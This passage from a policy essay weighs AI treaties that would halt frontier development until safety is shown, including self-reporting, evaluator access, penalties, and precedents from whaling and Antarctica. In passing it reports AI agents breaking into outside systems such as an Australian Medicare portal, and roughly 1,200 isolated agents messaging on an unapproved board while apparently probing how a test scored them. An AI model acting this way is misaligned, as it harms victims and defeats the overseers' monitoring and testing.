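His greatest worry about restraint in general is that it may concentrate power. If no neutral body can judge models, whoever judges them tends to be whoever builds them, either a single international project or one dominant country that forces the rules on everyone else. He dislikes the second possibility even if that country is a democracy. Dividing oversight among independent bodies would help, as would openness and sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date. But a sunset clause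 on the limits themselves would defeat the safety condition, because the limits would expire whether or not anyone had demonstrated safety.

Carlsmith also objects to very high fixed standards, such as a formal proof or near-total scientific agreement, because people die and other disasters can happen during the wait. He puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worth it as long as it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people now alive, concluded in 2026 that a delay of at most a few years would generally be justified.

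On this reasoning, officials who are 97% confident that a model is safe and gaining two points a year should keep waiting, while officials at 98% who gain a twentieth of a point a year should probably approve it. A fixed 99% standard would make both groups wait. But Carlsmith's reasoning concerns the actual risk, and a distrustful rival has only its own confidence to act on. A laboratory could make its model much safer every year while foreign officials stayed at 71%.

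### The case for accepting the cap

MIRI's researchers can accept most of the argument that a safety condition would work as a capability cap and still want that outcome. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If so, whoever judges safety would be right to refuse every permit, because granting one would be a guess. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so it makes sense to brake now.

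An open cap also has a practical advantage over a hidden one. If a government signed a treaty because the treaty promised permits, and inspectors then rejected one model after another, it would suspect that its rival had never meant to approve any, and it might well leave. An open cap would give it no such reason to feel cheated, but persuading it to sign would have been harder. Whether the risk of withdrawal outweighs the difficulty of persuasion probably depends on how soon the first laboratory applies for a permit.

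People who think unsafe models would do serious but limited harm are the most likely to reject this view. For them, a cap gives up too much, and an imperfect judge of safety may be better than none. Even for those who accept the view, the cap could still erode. Scher and colleagues write that if world leaders suspected a covert project, they might have to decide whether it was worse to let that project build superintelligence or to end the agreement and build it themselves.

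## When does a safety condition rest on the developer's own word?

A safety condition can also fail in the opposite way, when governments grant permits based on claims that nobody outside the laboratory has checked. Development then continues much as it would without a treaty, and other countries learn very little from the permits. This failure is harder to spot than a hidden cap because a laboratory that gets its permit has no reason to complain.

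An unchecked safety claim from a developer or its home government is a self-report. Some self-reports are credible. The bad test results that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra were believable because the company gave up a product by acting on them. Good results would have been less credible because the company stood to profit from them, and a treaty that grants permits depends on good results.

### From the laboratory to a foreign capital

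Suppose Chinese officials want to know whether a new American model is safe. The developer gives its answer to an American regulator, which sends the officials a certificate.

The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to write up, and internal warnings can go unheeded. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The regulator sees only what the developer submits and whatever else it thinks to ask for. An American regulator would then remove trade secrets and anything US intelligence agencies wanted to hide from a rival before reporting to Beijing. The removed material could include the model's skill at breaking into foreign networks, which is probably what Beijing would most want to know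 about.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of noticing a serious problem and a 70% chance of reporting one it has noticed. The regulator has a 90% chance of understanding the report and a 50% chance of passing it on. The foreign government then learns of about 25% of serious problems ($0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.5$).

News of an AI incident can be slow to reach a government, as it was in Australia in 2026. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the government, OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI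 emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email, three months after the break-in happened.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough". OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to anyone. Kwon also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

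The developer took almost eight weeks to find the problem and didn't disclose it for another four, so a friendly government remained unaware of it all summer without anyone having to lie. OpenAI has since promised to notify victims immediately, and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents. To find those incidents, it was spending over $500,000 a day running its models on roughly 7,000 chips to search about 50 petabytes of records. An inspectorate would need similar resources to do its own search, and it would be searching records that the developer keeps.

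### When honesty pays

A developer might also lie. Let $G$ be what the developer gains from a permit it could not get honestly, $p$ the chance that the lie is detected, and $F$ the penalty. Lying loses money on average only if $pF > G$. If the permit is worth \$10 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed \$50 billion.

A regulator could also cancel the permit of a company it caught lying. If it always did so before the company earned anything, a lying company would gain $G$ only if it wasn't caught, and the condition would become $pF > (1-p)G$.

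| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps its gain | Penalty needed if it loses the permit first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | \$200 billion | \$190 billion |
| 20% | \$50 billion | \$40 billion |
| 50% | \$20 billion | \$10 billion |
| 90% | \$11.1 billion | \$1.1 billion |

Existing fines are far below most of these figures. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving regulators misleading information. A 3% fine would reach \$50 billion only for a company with about \$1.7 trillion in annual revenue, more than twice that of any company in the world. The Act's highest rate, 7%, applies to banned uses of AI and would reach \$50 billion only for a company with about as much revenue as Walmart. California's law on frontier AI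 caps fines at \$1 million per violation.

Better inspection alone would not solve this. Under the 3% rule, a company with revenue of \$50 billion would owe at most \$1.5 billion, so it would profit from lying to get a permit worth \$10 billion even if it were certain to be fined. But if there were a 90% chance of detection and the permit were cancelled promptly, the same fine would be enough to make lying unprofitable. A treaty would therefore do better to combine strong inspection with quick cancellation than to rely on enormous fines, which governments might hesitate to impose on their leading companies.

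A company caught lying would usually lose more than the fine, because customers might leave and courts might award damages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These losses would help to deter lying, though a company in a race might still accept them.

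Penalties don't help when a developer is sincerely wrong. Heavy penalties for concealing problems can even make matters worse, because a company can protect itself by not looking for them. Drafters would probably want to treat prompt reports leniently and punish concealment harshly. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

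Cheating is even harder to deter when governments do it, since nobody can fine the United States or China. The obvious penalty is for the other side to leave the treaty, but it would then lose whatever protection the treaty gave it. Each government might therefore expect its rival to tolerate some cheating.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

A voluntary promise carries less risk for a company because the company can change it before breaking it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest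 protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

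Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors is a little like a treaty, because the company would hold back once it could see that others were being careful. But if every company made the same promise, each would wait for evidence from the others, and nobody would have to go first. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Until then, its chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether to go ahead. Its board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' systems already pose.

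The company had made revisions before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that it had changed its approach to the levels in 2024 and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the February policy. Some of these changes may be improvements, but a foreign government that had granted permits based on the February text would have been relying on an outdated document by April.

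### Letting outsiders in

The White House's response to the summer's incidents relied on companies checking themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported. It calls for technical controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the pact sets neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Companies can therefore choose who examines them and what the examination covers.

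In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

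Some companies have kept these promises better than others. Anthropic began by giving access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The terms in the table come from Reuters, Mother Jones and Apollo's announcement.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
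| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and employees | Its findings, but OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence. What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent support |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Anthropic arrangement is a clear improvement on this.

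thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that its arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the researchers and chooses which staff they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR story reposted as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

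OpenAI has also set rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which appear in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But the four assessors have quite different jobs. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

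These arrangements are too new to have produced much, but earlier outside reviews suggest what they can add. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident, as one of the reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt, later admitted. Even so, they gave the public an account of the behaviour of the agents under review from people OpenAI did not employ. METR reported two findings that an outsider could not have reached without the logs: about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had approved, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI's test scored them.

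In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers who trust METR can therefore rely on the report without seeing what was redacted.

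A foreign government has less reason to trust these assessors. The companies chose them and can end the arrangements, and the assessors are Western groups with close ties to the laboratories' researchers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. But a Chinese official would probably also worry about evaluators' loyalty to their own country, and might suspect that American intelligence agencies influenced what they published.

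### Regulators with a stake in the answer

A national regulator would have more power than these assessors, since it could refuse a permit. But it would be reluctant to refuse its own country's leading laboratory, and it may have to work under rules that the industry has softened. In May, the Trump administration drafted an order that gave the government 90 days to review frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that, after pushback from the industry, the President signed a version in June with 30 days. A shorter review may be adequate for some models, but a rival country would notice that the industry had persuaded the President to shorten it.

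China's regulators answer to the Communist Party, so a treaty cannot depend on them to defy it. Local officials may be as much of a problem, because they benefit from the investment and prestige that a successful laboratory brings to their province. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in industrial provinces under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors. Enforcement improved when Beijing bypassed them by sending its own inspection teams. International inspectors would help in the same way, by bypassing officials who have a motive to hide bad news.

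### Two ways to treat a declaration

Some arms control treaties have relied on states' word, while others have checked it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, joined it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

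In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. The deception lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual declarations since 1987, but no body checks them. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Governments would raise the same two objections to inspecting AI laboratories.

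Nuclear safeguards also start with a state's word. Each country declares its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then checks the declaration by measuring samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspections did not stop it from building a bomb, but other governments learned 13 years before its first nuclear test that its declaration was false.

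Inspectors can also miss what a state does not declare. Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites in the 1980s while it ran a secret enrichment programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency afterwards gained broader rights to visit sites and take environmental samples in states that agree to this. Chemical weapons inspections also depend on declarations. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, but they also found gaps in Syria's declaration for years after it joined in 2013.

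These systems work as well as they do because a false declaration leaves physical traces. To check a declaration about plutonium, for example, an inspector can compare the material that went into a plant with what came out. An AI agreement could check some claims the same way.

| What the developer declares | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Chips and training compute | Sales records, power use, and reruns of sample computations |
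| Security incidents | Activity logs, victims' own records, and interviews with staff |
| Results on dangerous-capability tests | The same tests, run by inspectors on the same model |
| Alignment | Nothing comparable yet, since a model may recognise a test |

A treaty based on the first three rows would go well beyond the Biological Weapons Convention, but the declaration about alignment would still be a self-report, no matter how often inspectors visited.

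Inspectors could, however, ask the people who trained the model. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for a wide range of claims, and Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's pilot does not go that far, because if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Interviews with a rival's scientists would raise fears of spying, and employees might be afraid to speak, especially in China. Even frank answers would not prove that a model was aligned, but if the scientists who built it had serious doubts, a foreign government would have good reason to refuse the permit.

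## What became of earlier bans that were meant to end once safety was shown?

Governments and scientists have banned several activities until somebody showed they were safe or set up proper controls. Four well-known cases are commercial whaling, mining in Antarctica, nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, and editing human embryos to produce children with altered genes. None of these bans has ended. Whaling is the only case in which scientists produced most of the evidence asked of them, so it is probably the best guide to how a safety condition for AI would work.

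### Whaling

A 1946 treaty created the International Whaling Commission to conserve whales so that people could go on hunting them. It did this badly, and in the 1960s whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the Commission adopted a clause that set every commercial catch limit at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The clause committed the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider setting other limits. It has no end date, so the limits stay at zero until the Commission changes them, although some accounts call this a ten-year moratorium.

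The International Whaling Commission's member governments decide whether to lift the ban on commercial whaling, with advice from a Scientific Committee of up to 200 whale biologists. Any change needs three-quarters of the votes. The ban passed by 25 votes to 7, or 78%, and a little over a quarter of the votes has been enough to keep it ever since.

The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catches, called the Revised Management Procedure. It uses only past catch records and estimates of how many whales are left. It allows smaller catches when the estimates are less certain, and no hunting of a stock that has fallen below 54% of its estimated original size. The committee tested competing versions on simulated whale populations over 100 years, including simulations in which the catch records were badly wrong.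 Few safety cases for AI come close to this standard. The committee recommended the method unanimously, and when the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the method a year later.

But the Commission had also agreed not to lift the ban until an inspection scheme was in place. This was a sensible condition, because Soviet fleets had hidden much of their catch from the Commission for decades, as Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed in 1993. Historians now estimate that the fleets failed to report roughly 180,000 whales, even though their ships carried Soviet inspectors.

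Negotiators then spent twelve years on the inspection scheme. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* lists what they disagreed about in 2001, including how many ships should carry international observers, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package with observers on most boats and, for about the first five years, hunting only in national waters. Some governments objected to any link between an inspection scheme and the end of the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the ban. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast and got 23. The working group declared an impasse the following year.

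Japan tried again in 2018 and lost by 41 votes to 27, according to *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling* by Earth Island Institute, a group that campaigns against whaling. If the ban had needed a three-quarters vote to continue, those 27 votes would have ended it. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where it says it sets quotas with the Commission's own method. The latest attempt to reopen the question, a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda, failed in October 2026 when Grenada withdrew it on the last day of the Commission's meeting (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

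The evidence did not end the ban because many member governments had come to oppose killing whales at all, whatever the size of the stock. They also had little reason to finish the inspection scheme, since finishing it would have removed an obstacle to whaling. Morishita, writing from a Japanese fisheries institute, argues in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (2013) that the 1982 clause requires the Commission to consider new catch limits. Opponents can answer that the clause does not require the Commission to adopt them.

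The Commission can act on scientific evidence when its members accept the purpose of the hunt. Indigenous communities in places such as Greenland and Alaska hunt whales for food under limits that also need a three-quarters vote. In 2024 the Scientific Committee agreed that the existing limits would not harm the stocks, and the Commission renewed them for six years without debate. This suggests that a safety condition for AI would work best among governments that want advanced AI as long as it is safe. Proof of alignment would not win the votes of members that opposed advanced AI for other reasons, such as unemployment.

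Whaling has also continued despite the ban. Norway objected in 1982, so the ban does not bind it. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection of its own. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), another campaign group's report, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024. That total is still less than one year's catch in the 1960s, and several species have recovered.

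### Mining in Antarctica

In 1988, after six years of negotiation, the governments that manage Antarctica agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining. Before any project began, they would have had to judge that the technology was safe, that scientists could monitor the environmental effects, and that someone could respond effectively to an accident. Opening an area to mining would have required consensus, and a regulatory committee would then have issued permits.

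The convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica by permit never took effect. It needed the agreement of every country that claims territory there. In 1989, Australia and France decided against it, shortly after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. Objections to mining of any kind defeated it before anyone had applied for a permit.

The Madrid Protocol of 1991 replaced the abandoned convention with a ban on all mineral activity except scientific research. The parties cannot lift the ban unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, including an agreed way of deciding whether mining is acceptable. They would therefore have to negotiate something like that convention again.

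The decision rests with the countries that have voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty, now 29. Until 2048 they can change the Protocol only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a review conference, where a change would need a majority that included three-quarters of the countries that had voting rights in 1991. ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol* explains that the change would take effect only after three-quarters of the current voting countries had ratified it, including all 26 from the 1991 group. Each of those 26 therefore has a permanent veto. ASOC is a coalition of environmental groups, but here it is describing the treaty's rules.

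The parties have received no evidence about the safety of Antarctic mining, and the condition for lifting the ban does not clearly require any, since it concerns law rather than science. They have mainly reaffirmed the ban. In 2016 they declared a "strong and unequivocal commitment" to it, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*. The voting rules become slightly easier in 2048, which people often mistake for the year the ban expires.

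The Protocol also lets countries withdraw under certain conditions, because the United States would not accept a ban it could never leave. If a review conference agrees on an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any country may leave with two years' notice. A single veto of the amendment could therefore free a country to leave and mine, although that country would first need a majority to support the amendment.

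### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those for civil engineering. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but gave it up during the negotiations in return for a review clause. Under that clause, members must hold a conference ten years after the treaty takes effect, and the conference must consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful purposes if any member asks.

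The members present would decide the case by consensus. They would then have to draft an amendment that rules out any military benefit from the explosions, and a single vote against the amendment would defeat it.

The evidence on peaceful nuclear explosions so far is discouraging. The United States set off 27 in its peaceful programme between 1961 and 1973. The 1962 Sedan test dug a crater about 390 metres wide in Nevada and spread fallout across several states. Others released natural gas from rock, but the gas was radioactive and no company sold it. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 peaceful explosions, some of which put out burning gas wells or created underground storage.

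Even a useful and clean nuclear explosion would probably fail the condition on military benefit, because an explosive that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and whoever sets it off learns about both uses. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as peaceful. AI models that find security holes raise the same problem.

The review has never taken place because it is due ten years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect, which has not happened. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 left nine missing, including the United States and China. Most countries observe the ban anyway, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature.

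### Editing the genes of future children

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

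The organisers had no legal power and left enforcement to national governments. They did not specify which society's consensus counted, how to measure it, or who would decide whether it had been reached. In 2017, a report by the US National Academies weakened the condition. It set strict criteria for possible trials and called for public debate, but did not require a broad consensus before a trial.

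In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had not shown that the method was safe, few scientists thought the girls needed it, and there was no consensus in favor of using it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year.

The scientific evidence that followed was mostly unfavorable. In 2020, three laboratories reported that editing human embryos could cause large, unintended losses of DNA near the target. The same year, an international commission concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers could make precise changes reliably. It also described which first uses might be acceptable, mainly for couples almost certain to pass on a serious disease. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was "unacceptable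 at this time" because neither the science nor the governance was ready.

Some scientists tried to replace the open-ended condition with a date. In 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues proposed in *Nature* that countries adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then allow particular uses if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad agreement among its people. Governments did not adopt the plan. In 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, while US start-ups were raising money to develop the technique.

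American law makes the safety condition especially hard to meet. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical trials, from acknowledging an application for a trial of heritable gene editing. A company with excellent evidence would have no regulator to show it to. A government could likewise leave AI developers with no one to review their safety evidence by refusing to fund the inspectors.

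### How treaties end when they state no condition

Most arms control and environmental treaties avoid these difficulties by giving no criteria for ending their limits. Finke (2026) surveyed eight such agreements in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none gives such criteria. Their drafters relied on time limits and withdrawal clauses.

| Treaty | Stated duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
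|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then a conference | Three months | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
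| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, though the Soviet Union cheated |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985), with the Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | Nobody has left |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years, then five-year extensions | Six months | It lapsed in 2009, and its successor expired in 2026 |
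| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States left, returned, and gave notice again in 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

A time limit forces governments to decide on a known date, whatever the evidence. In 1995 nearly every country chose to keep the non-proliferation treaty. The naval treaty ended because Japan wanted a larger fleet than it allowed, and an arms race followed. Nobody had to show in either case that the weapons had become less dangerous.

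The withdrawal clauses in the nuclear and biological weapons treaties usually require a member to cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, but the member decides whether the events qualify. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. Other governments can dispute such a claim, as many did when North Korea withdrew in 2003, but they cannot easily overrule it. A withdrawal clause in an AI agreement would let a government resume development without showing that it is safe. Finke would still include a withdrawal clause, along with a fixed term, because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

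Finke's finding is weaker evidence against safety conditions than it appears. The treaties on biological and nuclear weapons were never meant to end, so their drafters did not need criteria for ending them. His survey also leaves out the bans on whaling and Antarctic mining, whose drafters did write conditions for lifting them.

One of his eight, the Montreal Protocol, also contains a permit system that worked. The treaty banned the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but let members approve exceptions for essential uses. For years, on the advice of a technical panel, members allowed production for asthma inhalers, until manufacturers had switched to substitutes. The quantities were small, each approval soon expired, and everyone agreed that patients needed inhalers. Exemptions for AI in narrow uses such as drug discovery could have the same advantages, but a permit to train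 a more capable general model would not.

### How AI differs from these cases

People remember the bans that lasted, so these four cases probably make conditional bans look more permanent than they are. Biologists' 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, for instance, ended within a year or so. AI also differs from all four cases in its speed, the money involved and how easily others can see a violation.

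Whale populations change slowly, so the Scientific Committee could spend eight years on its method without much harm to the whales or to the science. Finke draws a similar contrast between ozone damage, which built up at a roughly steady rate, and AI, which grows exponentially. A catch limit of zero is as strict in 2026 as it was in 1986, but a fixed compute limit loosens as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, as MIRI assumes, the same limit would allow $3^8 = 6{,}561$ times as much effective compute after eight years of work on a safety standard.

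A ban lasts more easily when few people want to end it. Japan ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s, but only a few thousand by the 2010s. No company was mining in Antarctica, nuclear excavation had no customers, and most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. AI companies, by contrast, already have large revenues to protect. Finke expects them to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for easing the limits, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose. He adds that others might spend resources to keep the limits in place even after AI development could safely resume.

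Even the small whaling industry has attracted lobbying. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* reports that the country's whaling commissioner put Japanese aid at more than \$200 million over two decades. OceanCare campaigns against whaling, and the aid does not prove that Japan bought any votes, but a government with far more at stake in AI would have far more reason to try to buy them. An AI condition is less likely than the Antarctic one to go unused, and the people judging whether it had been met would face much heavier pressure to say yes.

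Violations of most of these bans are also easy to detect. Whaling needs ships, and the meat reaches shops where campaigners can test its DNA. A mine in Antarctica would need a port or an airfield. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, though the treaty is not in force. The main exception is gene editing. He Jiankui worked in secret, and the twins had been born by the time a journalist found his trial documents online. A training run in a small data centre would also be hard to detect, although a very large run still needs enough electricity to attract attention.

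Governments can tolerate a ban that never ends when they can see that their rivals are obeying it. When they can't see this, the high value of AI gives each government a reason to suspect the others and leave first. The whaling ban survived Japan's departure, and Japan now hunts a few hundred whales a year in its own waters. An AI agreement might collapse if the United States or China left, because the remaining members would fear falling behind.

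## Who would decide that the condition has been met, and by what rule?

The ban on commercial whaling has lasted partly because ending it takes three-quarters of the votes. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide who judges the evidence, how many judges must agree, and what happens if they can't.

Governments that distrust each other will often fail to agree on whether the condition has been met, so the outcome will often depend on what the agreement says happens when no decision is reached, which is easy to overlook. If the limits stay until everyone agrees to lift them, a single government can keep them in place by refusing, but if they lapse unless everyone agrees to renew them, a single government that wants to resume development can block the renewal.

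### A council of two

MIRI's draft gives the final decision to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. Either member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the monitoring. Other countries can suggest amendments, and the council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote.

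The articles do not specify a finding that would end the halt, so it would end when both governments wanted it to, whatever the evidence. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against "short-term pressures" to relax the limits. It is probably also the only rule either government would accept, since neither is likely to let other countries overrule it on its own AI industry.

The rule works badly when one of the two is the suspect. The council must reach consensus before inspectors can make a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and again to find that a country broke the agreement. Read literally, the draft lets the United States block an inspection of an American site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these visits, inspectors go ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop them within 12 hours. No country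 is known to have requested such a visit under the convention, so nobody knows how well its rule would work in a real dispute.

### What a second judge adds

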